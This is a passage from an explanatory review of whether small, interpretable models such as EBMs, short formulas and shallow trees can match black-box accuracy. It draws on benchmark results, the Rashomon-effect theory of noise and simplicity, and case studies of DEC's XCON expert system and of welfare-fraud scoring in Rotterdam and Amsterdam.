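The version with added powers and products was more accurate than either, but its formulas were much longer than those of ordinary linear regression, even after lasso removed some terms. With 20 features, including all squares and two-feature products gives 230 terms before lasso removes any, and adding all third-degree terms gives 1,770. Billa and colleagues regard this method as showing a clear trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

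Extra nodes added little accuracy to classification trees in a comparison of two training methods. The standard method chooses one split at a time, while the other searches for the best small tree. The search produced trees with far fewer nodes that were only slightly less accurate, but training took about a hundred times as long.

Even one or two interactions between features may matter for GAMs. Kraus and colleagues had earlier found that the GAM with neural-network curves could outperform EBMs, but they ran the EBMs without any interactions. Billa and colleagues think this restriction explains why their own results favour the EBM instead.

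Symbolic regression provides the best evidence for small models in this comparison. It searches for a short formula built from operations such as addition, multiplication and logarithms, and Billa and colleagues class its formulas as simulatable. The EBM ranked higher, but the two models' raw R² scores did not differ significantly.

The formulas did relatively worse on large datasets. The chosen formulas stayed very short however much data there was, and the researchers suspect that the penalty for length kept the method from using finer patterns that the data could support. Training time wasn't the cause, since tripling it on ten of the large datasets made almost no difference. Short formulas, like engineered features, can also lack an obvious meaning.

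The researchers also tested the methods on cases that differed systematically from the training data, for example by training without the highest quarter of outcomes. The EBM, symbolic regression and the neural-network GAM still ranked highest. Decision trees and the long polynomial formulas did worse relative to the other methods, and lasso held up better than they did. Some of the accuracy from the extra polynomial terms may therefore disappear when new cases differ from the training data.

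### EBMs against black boxes

Billa and colleagues tested no black-box models, so their rankings can't show how much accuracy the best transparent method gives up. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) did include black boxes in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, where they compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used models on twenty tabular datasets. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data. Their interpretability scale is open to question, because it rated decision trees low, which Billa and colleagues consider counter-intuitive.

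Most direct comparisons report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a model that predicts loan defaults, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUROC even if its probabilities are all too high.

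In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) compared ten models on answers from 442,067 people in an American health survey. The models had to identify the 5.7 per cent who said they had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack. With 37 features, the EBM had an AUROC of 0.8430 and CatBoost, a boosted tree ensemble, had 0.8439. Given 10,000 pairs of people, each pairing someone who had had a heart attack with someone who had not, CatBoost would rank about nine more pairs correctly than the EBM.

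Before the analysis, the researchers decided to call the EBM "non-inferior" if it trailed another model by less than 0.005. It met this standard against all nine others. But all ten models were within 0.0045 of one another, and logistic regression was only 0.0035 behind the best, so complex models had little advantage over a weighted sum on this task. The study supports both Rudin's claim about logistic regression and the case for EBMs, but it can't show how well EBMs do when flexible models have a real advantage.

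The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. The models initially used two more features, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, both of which may have resulted from the heart attack the models were supposed to detect. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models.

Models with nearly equal AUROCs can still score the same person differently. The EBM's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with those of the tree ensembles, but at only 0.83 with those of two tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many tables. Someone the EBM scores as high-risk may therefore rank lower under an equally accurate network.

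The next table shows these results alongside two other sets. One is from Schwartz and colleagues, who predicted defaults on the lending platform Lending Club. The other is from *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025), which reprints results for three standard datasets from the documentation of InterpretML, the software package that contains the EBM. All figures are AUROCs.

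| Task | Logistic regression | EBM | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past heart attack, 37 features | 0.8405 | 0.8430 | 0.8440 |
| Past heart attack, 15 features | 0.8192 | 0.8225 | 0.8224 |
| Loan default, all features | 0.6653 | 0.6744 | 0.6687 |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.898 | 0.890 |
| Card fraud | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The EBM matches or slightly beats the best black box on five of the six tasks. Some of these results are weaker than they look, because Schwartz and colleagues didn't tune their black box extensively and the last three rows come from the EBM's developers. When Liyanage and Thayasivam trained an EBM on the heart disease data, it scored 0.887. The new run changed the score by more than the gap between the EBM and logistic regression.

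### A less favourable leaderboard

EBMs do worse on *TabArena*, a broader benchmark. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51, rejecting the others for reasons such as duplication, poor quality, very small size or the lack of a real prediction task. They initially tested sixteen models, including EBMs, and have kept the leaderboard open to new ones.

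TabArena ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A model gains points by beating other models on a dataset, and a model rated 400 points above another should beat it ten times for each loss. TabArena sets the scale so that a random forest, a common tree ensemble, has 1,000 points with default settings.

One version of the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026) has 99 entries because most models appear with several settings. The EBM scores 1,043 with default settings and 1,150 at its best, when it is tuned and averaged over several versions. TabM, a neural network, scores 1,300 with default settings. With that 150-point lead, TabM should beat the best EBM entry on about 70 per cent of datasets. The ratings are uncertain, and the lower limit for the best EBM entry is about 960, which is below the random forest's rating.

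The best models are much further ahead of the EBM, by well over 700 points. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports a rating of 1,904 for a tabular foundation model in fourth place and a rating 94 points higher for the leader. The gap is approximate because these ratings come from another version of the leaderboard with different entries.

Elo counts wins and ignores their size. A model that always beat the EBM by 0.0009, CatBoost's margin in the heart attack study, would get a far higher rating. TabArena's "improvability" measure is more informative here. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines it as the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the given model's error, averaged over all datasets.

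The EBM's improvability is 16.4 per cent at its best. For an EBM with an AUROC of 0.900 (an error of 0.100), reducing the error by that percentage would raise the AUROC to 0.916. The measure uses whichever method did best on each dataset, so no single method achieves this reduction everywhere. TabM's improvability is 11.6 per cent. The EBM's disadvantage is therefore moderate on average, though larger than the differences in the heart attack study.

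TabArena also leaves out the kind of work Rudin thinks matters most. Erickson and colleagues add no new features to the datasets, and they acknowledge that doing so could raise accuracy and change the ranking. Their results therefore don't show how an EBM would compare after an expert had spent a month using it to improve the data.

### Accurate EBMs are often too large to simulate

These comparisons are mostly about EBMs, and people often cite them as evidence that transparent models can be as accurate as black boxes. That conclusion is reasonable if "transparent" means decomposable, since a reader can study an EBM's curves one at a time. But the EBM in the heart attack study had 37 features and a set of interactions, so a reader would have to combine at least 37 effects to predict its output, and few people could keep them all in mind. Billa and colleagues also class EBMs as decomposable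 and reserve "simulatable" for small trees and short formulas.

An EBM with many terms can also contain odd patterns that are easy to miss. In the full credit model, one interaction chart implied that applicants with small loans and high salaries were more likely to default than applicants with large loans and low salaries, even though the separate curves for loan size and income were sensible. Schwartz and colleagues found the chart because EBMs make such terms visible, but they also call checking a model with so many features daunting.

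The EBM scores in TabArena come from models that are even harder to read. By default, the benchmark trains eight copies of a model on different parts of the data and averages their predictions. The highest-scoring EBM entry also combines versions with different settings. An average of several EBMs' probabilities is not exactly a sum of curves, so the charts of a single EBM would describe that entry only approximately.

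An EBM may match a black box's accuracy because it can have dozens of detailed curves, which a small model can't. Matching results for EBMs are therefore little evidence that a four-leaf tree or a scoring system on a card would do as well.

### Results for models small enough to read whole

Logistic regression, the simplest model in most of these comparisons, came within 0.004 of the best model on four of the six tasks in the table. It trailed by 0.009 on loan default and by 0.021 on income, which means about 210 more mistakes in every 10,000 pairs. But a formula with 37 or more features isn't small. The heart attack study also included a logistic regression with only 15 features, all of which people can report about themselves. It trailed the EBM with the same features by only 0.003, but both models scored about 0.02 lower than they did with all 37 features.

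The credit study reduced the number of features further. Schwartz and colleagues trained XGBoost, a boosted tree ensemble, on all the features, ranked them by importance with a post-hoc method, and then trained EBMs on only the highest-ranked ones. With 20 features, the EBM's AUROC fell from 0.6744 to 0.6720, still above the 0.6687 of XGBoost with all the features. They report that accuracy hardly improved beyond ten features, so they recommend cutting the 86 features to ten. Adding up to nine interactions raised the F1 score by at most 0.4 per cent, so they suggest that lenders may be able to leave interactions out.

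The reduced model is simpler than its feature count suggests, because six of the ten highest-ranked features are yes-or-no answers, such as whether the applicant rents a home, that need only one number each. The other four are credit score, loan amount, income and the ratio of debt to income. Without interactions, an EBM with these features would have four curves and six fixed adjustments. A loan officer could work through that on paper and might even memorize it.

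This result is limited to one dataset, on which every model predicted poorly. With an AUROC of 0.67, a model ranks about a third of pairs in the wrong order, and the other 76 features may have held little additional information. Finding the ten features also required a black box, although the EBM's own ranking was similar.

A model with few features can still be large. Rossberg and colleagues selected the ten most predictive features in a dataset, kept the five that people rated easiest to understand, and report that classification performance stayed high. Five features are within the usual estimates of working memory, but the models they tried included random forests, which can have thousands of leaves even with five features.

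Rudin's main example is a truly small model. It has three rules and predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.

Rudin reports that this list, which predicts no arrest for everyone its rules don't cover, is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use and that takes more than 130 factors. Other black boxes might be more accurate than COMPAS, but she also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted rearrest about equally well, for many definitions and types of crime.

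A short list of factors has a practical advantage that benchmarks on clean data don't measure. If staff make a mistake in 1 per cent of entries on a form with 130 factors, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error. With three factors, about 3 per cent will.

Social scientists found a similar result for other life outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge, a prediction contest whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. The contest used a long-running study of more than 4,000 American families, with almost 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine. Participants predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers compared the entries with a linear or logistic regression that used only four predictors, which an expert had chosen.

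The best of 160 teams did only somewhat better than this four-variable benchmark, though many used complex methods and thousands of variables. The winning R² was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The benchmark lost little accuracy, but mainly because nobody could predict these outcomes well. This could equally be a reason not to use any model for decisions about individual families.

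Small models come close to large ones in several of these cases, but the cases are few and most involve outcomes that are hard to predict. Plain linear models and shallow trees clearly fall behind when the data contain strong nonlinear patterns, as in many of the regression datasets that Billa and colleagues used. The benchmarks seldom include the smallest models. TabArena, for example, has linear models only as a simple baseline, and its original sixteen models include no single decision trees or scoring systems.

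### Images and free text

All the datasets so far are tables whose columns someone has already defined. In an image, the inputs are the brightness values of pixels, and no single pixel means much. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 of these values. If a cat moves slightly to the left, almost every value changes, so a short list of rules about particular pixels can't recognise it.

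Linear models lose accuracy even on simple images. In 1998, Yann LeCun and colleagues compared methods for reading handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. A linear model on the raw pixels misread 12 per cent of the test digits, while a neural network designed for images misread about 1 per cent. The linear model had 7,850 parameters, so it wasn't small. Digits are among the easiest image tasks because each picture contains one centred symbol on a plain background, and a linear model would do much worse on ordinary photographs.

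Free text causes similar problems. A small rule set could check a loan applicant's letter for a few words, such as "redundancy" or "promotion". It would treat "I was offered a promotion" and "I was refused a promotion" alike unless someone added a rule to distinguish them, and applicants can express the same fact in many other ways. A linear model with a coefficient for every word covers more vocabulary, but it can have tens of thousands of coefficients and still ignores word order.

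People can sometimes avoid the problem by first turning text into meaningful features. The data on New York's electrical grid included free-text repair tickets, but after processing the data, Rudin's team still got its best results from sparse models. A small model can work well on such features, but its accuracy depends on the people or programs that extract them. If a neural network extracts them, the final formula may be short enough to read even though most of the computation happens in a black box.

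## Why a small model can match a large one, and when it cannot

The best-known argument that accuracy and simplicity conflict comes from the statistician Leo Breiman. In 2001 he wrote that medical and financial data come from complex systems, and that simple formulas applied to such data usually lose accuracy and information. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, quotes him at length to disagree with him.

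Breiman helped create CART, the standard method for growing a decision tree one split at a time, and invented the random forest. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Forests predicted better, but he accepted that doctors could not interpret "fifty trees hooked together". Trees and forests consist of the same readable tests, so the extra accuracy seems to come from having more tests.

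His case is stronger because a family of large models usually contains the small ones. Every tree of depth 3, for example, is also in the family of trees of depth at most 10. The best model in the larger family is therefore at least as accurate as the best model in the smaller one. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) point out in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* that this holds for any restriction to interpretable models, however people define "interpretable".

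### What a restriction costs and saves

A lender, however, doesn't get the best model in a family. Training picks the model that fits the past records best, and part of that fit may be due to chance. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore split a model's error on new cases into two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the error of the best model in the family. The estimation error is the extra error incurred because training picks a different model. Restricting the family cannot lower the approximation error, but it often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller family has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the data.

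Suppose the best possible linear formula misclassifies 22 per cent of loan applicants and the best possible tree ensemble misclassifies 20 per cent. With 500 past records, training might add 1 percentage point to the formula's error and 5 to the ensemble's, so the formula has the lower error, at 23 per cent against 25. With 500,000 records, training might add almost nothing to either, and the ensemble's error is lower by about 2 points. Breiman's argument is only about the approximation error (the 22 and 20 per cent here), so it is most convincing when data are plentiful.

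Predictable outcomes also favour large models. In the standard guarantees, estimation error shrinks in proportion to √(C/m), where m is the number of records and C is the family's capacity, a measure of how many patterns of answers it can produce. If a family contains a nearly perfect model, the error can shrink much faster, in proportion to C/m. With 10,000 records, if neither family contains such a model, the value is 0.05 for a small family with a capacity of 25 and 0.10 for a large one with a capacity of 100, which favours the small family. If only the large family contains one, its value falls to 0.01. These figures leave out constants, but they show how a large family can be better on both parts of the error when the outcome follows a complex rule with little chance involved.

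### How noise makes many models nearly equal

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) defines accuracy and interpretability as being in conflict when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Rudin replies to Breiman that, when outcomes are noisy, the set of accurate models is often so large that some of them are likely to be simple.

Breiman had noticed this abundance and named it the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set is the set of all models in a family that predict almost as well as the best one. If the best tree misjudges 30 per cent of past borrowers and the lender allows a margin of 1 percentage point, the set contains every tree that misjudges at most 31 per cent. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole family.

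Noise can bring more models within the margin. Suppose one model is wrong about 10 per cent of borrowers and a simpler one about 14 per cent. Then chance events, such as illnesses and inheritances, reverse the outcomes of a random 20 per cent of borrowers. The first model is now wrong in 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 26 per cent of cases, and the simpler one in 28.4 per cent. The gap has shrunk from 4 points to 2.4, so with a margin of 3 points the simpler model joins the Rashomon set. It still misses the same part of the underlying pattern, but missing that part now lowers accuracy by less.

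Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe a longer route from noise to simple models, which includes the analyst's own decisions:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. In the example above, the variance of the first model's error on a single case rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. The researchers proved that this happens for several types of noise.
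2. Greater variability makes results on the training data less reliable. The proof here is of an upper limit on the gap between training and test error. The limit rises with noise, which makes a wider gap likely but doesn't guarantee one.
3. The analyst notices the gap when testing on held-out data and switches to a simpler family. On four datasets, the tree depth that did best in such tests fell as the researchers added noise.
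4. A larger share of the simpler family is nearly as good as its best member. As trees get deeper, the number of bad trees grows much faster than the number of good ones. The researchers proved this for complete trees under certain conditions, and found the same pattern for trees and linear models on 19 datasets.

The researchers also added noise to twelve datasets by reversing up to 25 per cent of the outcomes, then counted the good trees of depth 4 again. On average, the number rose with noise. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments like this one.

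A large Rashomon set can be a bad sign, because if outcomes were pure chance, every model would be equally accurate and none would be useful. The amount of noise also depends on which features the lender records. Defaults that look random given three features may be partly predictable from a fourth, and a larger model might then have more structure to fit.

### From many good models to a simple one

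The other half of the argument is that a large set of good models probably contains a simple one. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) first proves this for an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. Suppose there are 100,000 complex models, 1 per cent of them are good, and the sample contains 526 models. The chance that the sample misses every good model is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a per cent. If only 0.1 per cent are good, the sample needs about 5,000 models for similar confidence.

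Real families of readable models aren't random samples, so all the small trees might be bad even if many large trees are good. The researchers therefore prove a second result under two more realistic conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and a small change in a model's predictions must cause only a small change in its measured error. If both hold and the Rashomon set is large enough, it contains several simple models.

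The first condition is harder to meet. Approximation theory, the study of how well some functions can imitate others, shows when it holds. For instance, a step function with ten levels can match any curve with values between 0 and 1 to within 0.05. But the number of constant pieces needed can grow very quickly with the number of features. One standard guarantee for approximating smooth functions has an error proportional to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of pieces and d is the number of features. Halving the guaranteed error takes twice as many pieces with one feature and 1,024 times as many with ten.

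These theorems prove that simple, accurate models exist if the conditions hold, but not that the conditions hold for a lender's data. Some versions of the conditions can't be checked, because they depend on the models' accuracy on all future cases.

The researchers estimated the Rashomon ratio on 38 real classification datasets by sampling trees of depth 7. On the datasets with the largest ratios, five common methods, from logistic regression to random forests, had training results within about 5 percentage points of one another, and all did about as well on new data. So when very different methods score alike, the Rashomon set may be large, and searching for a readable model may be worthwhile. In the heart attack study, for instance, ten models had almost the same accuracy.

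But the estimated ratios were tiny, with only about one good tree in 10³⁹ or 10⁴⁰ even on the datasets with "large" ratios. At that rate, a random sample would need more than 10³⁹ models to contain a good one with high probability. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are at most about 3 × 10¹¹ trees of depth 3, so the theorem about random samples can't explain why small trees work on such data. If small trees do well, it's because good models are unusually common among them, as the second theorem assumes and the experiments suggest.

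Rudin concludes that a strong Rashomon effect and a conflict between accuracy and simplicity generally don't occur together, provided that simple functions can represent the complex ones well enough. Much of this conclusion follows from that condition, since a simple model that closely approximates a complex one will be about as accurate even without noise. Noise helps because a rougher approximation is then good enough.

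Part of her disagreement with Breiman is about what "simple" means. She thinks he had in mind only linear models and CART trees, whereas she includes GAMs and carefully optimised trees that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. A GAM can let the risk of rearrest fall with age and then level off, which a linear model can't. CART can miss a good small tree that a full search would find. Breiman may therefore have been right about the simple models he knew. In the theorem about random samples, "simpler" only means that a model comes from a smaller family, so a GAM with 40 curves could qualify even though nobody could simulate it.

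### When the setting changes

So far, the new cases have come from the same source as the training data. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) argues that in another hospital, region or period, a linear model may do better than a more complex one because it can't learn complicated patterns that hold only in the original setting.

In their main result, the best possible prediction is ℓ + g in training and ℓ + h in the new setting, where ℓ is a linear part that both settings share, and g and h are nonlinear parts that may differ. The features have the same distribution in both settings. The flexible model has learned ℓ + g, and the linear model has learned only ℓ.

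The correct prediction in the new setting is ℓ + h, so the linear model is off by h and the flexible model is off by h − g. Their average squared errors, apart from noise that affects both equally, are

linear model: average of h²

flexible model: average of (h − g)² = average of h² − 2 × average of gh + average of g²

Subtracting the first from the second gives the flexible model's extra error:

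extra error = average of g² − 2 × average of gh

The average of g² is the squared size of the nonlinear part learned in training, and the average of gh is its overlap with the nonlinear part in the new setting. The linear model has the lower error whenever the overlap is less than half the squared size. For example, if the squared size is 1 and the overlap is 0.3, the extra error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the linear model's error is lower by 0.4. If the overlap is 0.8 instead, the extra error is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the linear model's error is higher by 0.6.

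The threshold is one half because the flexible model applies the old pattern at full strength. If the pattern has 30 per cent of its old strength in the new setting, the linear model misses 0.3 of it and the flexible model overshoots by 0.7, giving squared errors of 0.09 and 0.49. At 80 per cent, the linear model misses 0.8 and the flexible model overshoots by 0.2.

Limited data can raise the threshold. If estimation adds 0.5 to the flexible model's squared error and 0.1 to the linear model's, and the size is still 1, the linear model has the lower error whenever the overlap is below 0.7. This version also assumes that the estimation errors aren't systematically related to the nonlinear patterns, which Lin and colleagues call a strong simplification.

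Unrecorded factors are one reason nonlinear patterns might not last. In one region, for example, people with almost no recorded debt might default often because they borrow from informal lenders. A flexible model could learn a curve that assigns extra risk to very low debt. In a region without informal lenders, that curve would penalise careful borrowers. A random split of the first region's records wouldn't reveal the problem, because the pattern holds in both halves. Lin and colleagues recommend holding out whole regions or periods instead.

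The argument doesn't hold if the linear part changes too. A postcode score might predict default in one city but not in another, and a linear model would learn it just as readily. When a nonlinear pattern is stable, leaving it out only makes predictions worse. An analyst with data from several settings can also train a flexible model to keep the patterns that recur and drop the rest. The result applies to squared error when predicting numbers, so yes-or-no decisions need a separate analysis.

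Lin and colleagues report no experiments, and the tests by Billa and colleagues on shifted data only partly support the argument. Long polynomial formulas lost ground in those tests, but EBMs, which are also nonlinear, stayed among the best. The argument is also about linearity, not size, since a linear formula with 500 terms would have the same advantage over a flexible model as one with three.

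### Patterns that no small tree can capture

For some patterns, no small tree is accurate, however much data the analyst has. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask when a decision tree can imitate a given yes-or-no pattern. Their answer depends on the pattern and on which tests the tree may use. They measure complexity by depth and prove that exactly one of three things is true:

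- Trees can't imitate the pattern to every desired accuracy.
- Trees can imitate it as closely as anyone likes, but no fixed relation between accuracy and depth holds for all distributions of cases.
- One fixed depth is enough for every accuracy and every distribution.

A disc drawn on a flat surface can illustrate all three. The tree must classify points as inside or outside the disc. If its tests use only a point's horizontal position, it gives the same answer for the disc's centre and for a point directly above it, outside the disc, so some error remains at any depth. If each test can use any straight line and check which side the point is on, the tree can enclose the disc in a polygon. More sides make the polygon more accurate, but if the cases crowd closer and closer to the edge, the tree needs ever more tests.

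If no cases fall in a ring around the disc, the polygon's boundary only has to lie within that ring, and the tree's depth no longer depends on how the other cases are distributed. For a disc with a radius of 1 and a ring 0.1 wide, eight sides are enough. A ring 0.01 wide takes 23 sides, and one 0.001 wide takes 71. A small tree is therefore easier to find for a lender whose good and bad borrowers differ clearly than for one with many borderline cases.

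The choice of tests can matter even more. Suppose half of all payments come from account 0 and the rest come equally from 1,000 other accounts, and a tree has to recognise payments from the others. If it can only check for the others one at a time, with tests such as "Is this account 17?", it needs 900 tests to bring its error down to 5 per cent. It needs only one test if it can check for account 0 directly. A tree that tests raw inputs such as pixels also needs many tests, because each one gives little information about the answer.

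Even a pattern with a fixed depth may need a tree too large for anyone to read. In their proof, Bressan and colleagues merge several shallow trees into one, and the number of leaves can grow as fast as it does when merging the trees of an ensemble. They also prove only that a suitable tree exists, and leave open how much data or computing it takes to find one.

### When the small model is hard to find

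Finding a small model can be harder than finding a large one that makes the same predictions. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule set with three rules, each a list of yes-or-no conditions of any length. Even if such a rule set fits the data perfectly, no program can reliably learn a good one in polynomial time, unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false.

The task becomes easy if the answer may be longer. Any set of three short rules like these is equivalent to one long rule in which each condition is a choice between three simpler ones, such as "low debt or high income or no missed payments". A program can turn every such triple into a new feature and quickly find which ones belong in the rule. With 20 original features and their opposites, there are 40³ = 64,000 triples. The long rule can be as accurate as the three short ones, but it may contain too many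 triples for a person to read.

This is a worst-case result, and modern programs often do much better on real data. Rudin reports that they can find accurate, sparse trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

### Conditions for and against small models

A small model is most likely to match a large one when a lender has only a few hundred records, defaults depend heavily on luck, and the columns already measure useful things like income and missed payments. A large model would then fit many patterns that arose by chance, while a small one could capture most of what the lender can reliably learn from the records. If the lender also plans to use the model in another region, leaving out detailed patterns may help, as long as the simple ones still hold there.

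The balance is different for a card company that has data on hundreds of millions of payments and faces a stable pattern of fraud that depends on the order, place and timing of many purchases. With that much data, even a very flexible model has little estimation error, so a small model would keep losing accuracy for every real pattern it couldn't express.

Rudin sees the main division as between noisy and non-noisy problems. Predicting whether someone will be rearrested within two years is noisy because the outcome depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, while the answer to whether a photograph contains a chair is already fixed. She puts computer vision and language in the non-noisy group, where neural networks dominate.

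Some problems, however, combine a noisy outcome with raw inputs. A hospital might use chest scans to predict which patients will have a heart attack within a year. The noisy outcome favours a small model, but the inputs are pixels, so before using one the hospital would need to extract meaningful measurements from each scan, such as heart size.

An analyst can often find out whether a small model can match a large one by training several flexible models before searching for a small one. If the flexible models do no better than logistic regression on data from a later year or another region, it is worth searching for a still smaller model. If they do clearly better, the extra structure they found is probably real, and the analyst can add complexity to a simple model in stages, starting with a few curves and then a few interactions, to see how much is needed.

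## Transparent systems in use, large and small

The people who maintain a deployed model need to know what a change will do, while the people it scores may want to know why they got their result. Accounts of real systems show what each group managed to find out, but these accounts are a biased sample, because journalists look for systems that cause harm and developers publish their successes. Organisations also rarely run a small and a large model on the same decisions, so a case can show that a model was hard to maintain or contained an error, but seldom that a different model would have done better.

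### Six thousand rules at a computer maker

Customers of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, could choose from a wide variety of components, and some of their orders contained incompatible parts or lacked essential ones. Technical editors checked the orders by hand until John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University wrote XCON, a program that completed each order and worked out where every component should go. XCON was an expert system, meaning it applied if-then rules that people had written to capture specialists' knowledge. The rules weren't learned from data, but a person could read them like any other rule set.

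Polit's *R1 And Beyond* reports that XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980, about 1,000 when DEC's staff took over its maintenance, and 2,500 by the mid-1980s. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports 6,200 rules after seven years, with about half of the rules changing every year. At that size, this is an average of about twelve rules per working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

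A single rule was easy to follow. One, for example, applied only when the program had reached the step of mounting options in containers, and dealt with whether a particular disk drive could go into a cabinet. It was harder to foresee how a new rule would affect the others, because XCON's rules had no fixed sequence. At each step, the program found every rule whose conditions matched the current state of the customer's order and applied one of them. This changed the state, so different rules could match next. If several rules matched, the programming language generally gave priority to those that matched more recent information or had more conditions. A maintainer who added a very specific rule could therefore stop an older one from applying without editing it or even knowing about it. With 750 rules, there are about 281,000 pairs that might conflict, and with 6,200 there are about 19 million.

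DEC responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it. In the old version, knowledge about when to do each step was scattered through the conditions of individual rules. In RIME, each rule belonged to a subtask and had a stated role there, such as proposing an action, ruling one out or carrying one out. The product range had become too complex for one maintainer to cover, and dividing the rules into modules let maintainers specialise. A rewrite like this can help even if it removes no rules, because maintainers have to consider less of the system before making a change. Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version's potential while DEC was still writing it, so their paper can't show how well it worked over the years. The computer scientist Bernd Neumann compared XCON with three other configuration systems and concluded that an architecture very different from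 conventional rules would suit such systems.

Size was only one cause of the trouble. Polit recalls that most of the first maintainers were engineers without expertise in AI, and that none of them knew XCON's programming language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over a system of 1,000 rules. DEC later trained the people who would support its expert systems through a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. The products also kept changing, so the rules had to change too. A system of 6,200 rules that never had to change might have caused few problems.

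### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model to rank some 30,000 people on welfare by their risk of fraud, and investigated those ranked highest. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains that the model took 315 inputs and was a boosted ensemble of 500 decision trees. Each tree had up to nine questions, so the whole model could have 4,500. A question about whether a person is female is easy to understand, but in an ensemble of such deep trees, the question alone doesn't show whether being female raises the final score.

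The journalists wanted the model file, the code that had produced it and the training data. Getting these took nearly two years, and of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam gave them so much access. The city first sent the code, the list of variables with their relative importance, and its own evaluations of the model. It later released the trained model but refused to share the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent a file of charts, whose source code the journalists found to contain the real records, without names or postcodes. Feathers (2023) notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities disclose less than Rotterdam chose to.

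The main findings came from experiments on the model, not from reading its trees. To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the records, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the high-risk threshold, and people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch.

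The same method separated parenthood from the circumstances that tend to go with it. In the original records, parents were overrepresented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists changed every record to show one child and left everything else the same, the factor fell to 1.09. This method works on any model you can run, including a neural network, so the journalists gained more from having access to the model than from being able to read its trees.

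The city withheld the fraud labels, which record what earlier investigations had found, so Braun and colleagues could not answer some questions, such as whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. They learned from internal documents that the model was only 50 per cent better at finding fraud than random selection. Random checks had found some kind of violation in about 21 per cent of cases, so 100 people flagged by the model would include about 32 violators, compared with about 21 among 100 people chosen at random.

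The training data had too few young people, a defect that nobody could have found by inspecting the trees. It included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample of that size would have had about 880. Age was by far the most important variable, and young people got higher scores, so the model had learned its most influential pattern with very few examples at the young end of the range.

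City staff had everything the journalists lacked, but that didn't guarantee that they understood the model. Their code included a script for testing whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used the script. Accounts differ on why Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. The city told the journalists that its own assessments had found bias it could not eliminate. A story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund instead cites external auditors, who found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could bias its results.

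van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have identified the biases before using the model by examining its input categories and their history. The list of inputs does give a strong warning, with about 20 variables on language alone, as well as caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It can't show how large an effect is, though, as the two figures for parents demonstrate. A city could use the list to decide which inputs to leave out, and would still have to run tests to learn what the remaining ones do together.

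Amsterdam later tried a much smaller model for a similar task, as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* recounts. The city chose an EBM with 15 features and left out age, gender and nationality. The first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data to correct this, but in a live pilot in 2023 the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. The city then abandoned the project. The developers could read all 15 curves, but they had to count the model's errors to find out which new applicants it wrongly flagged more often.

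### COMPAS and its simple rivals

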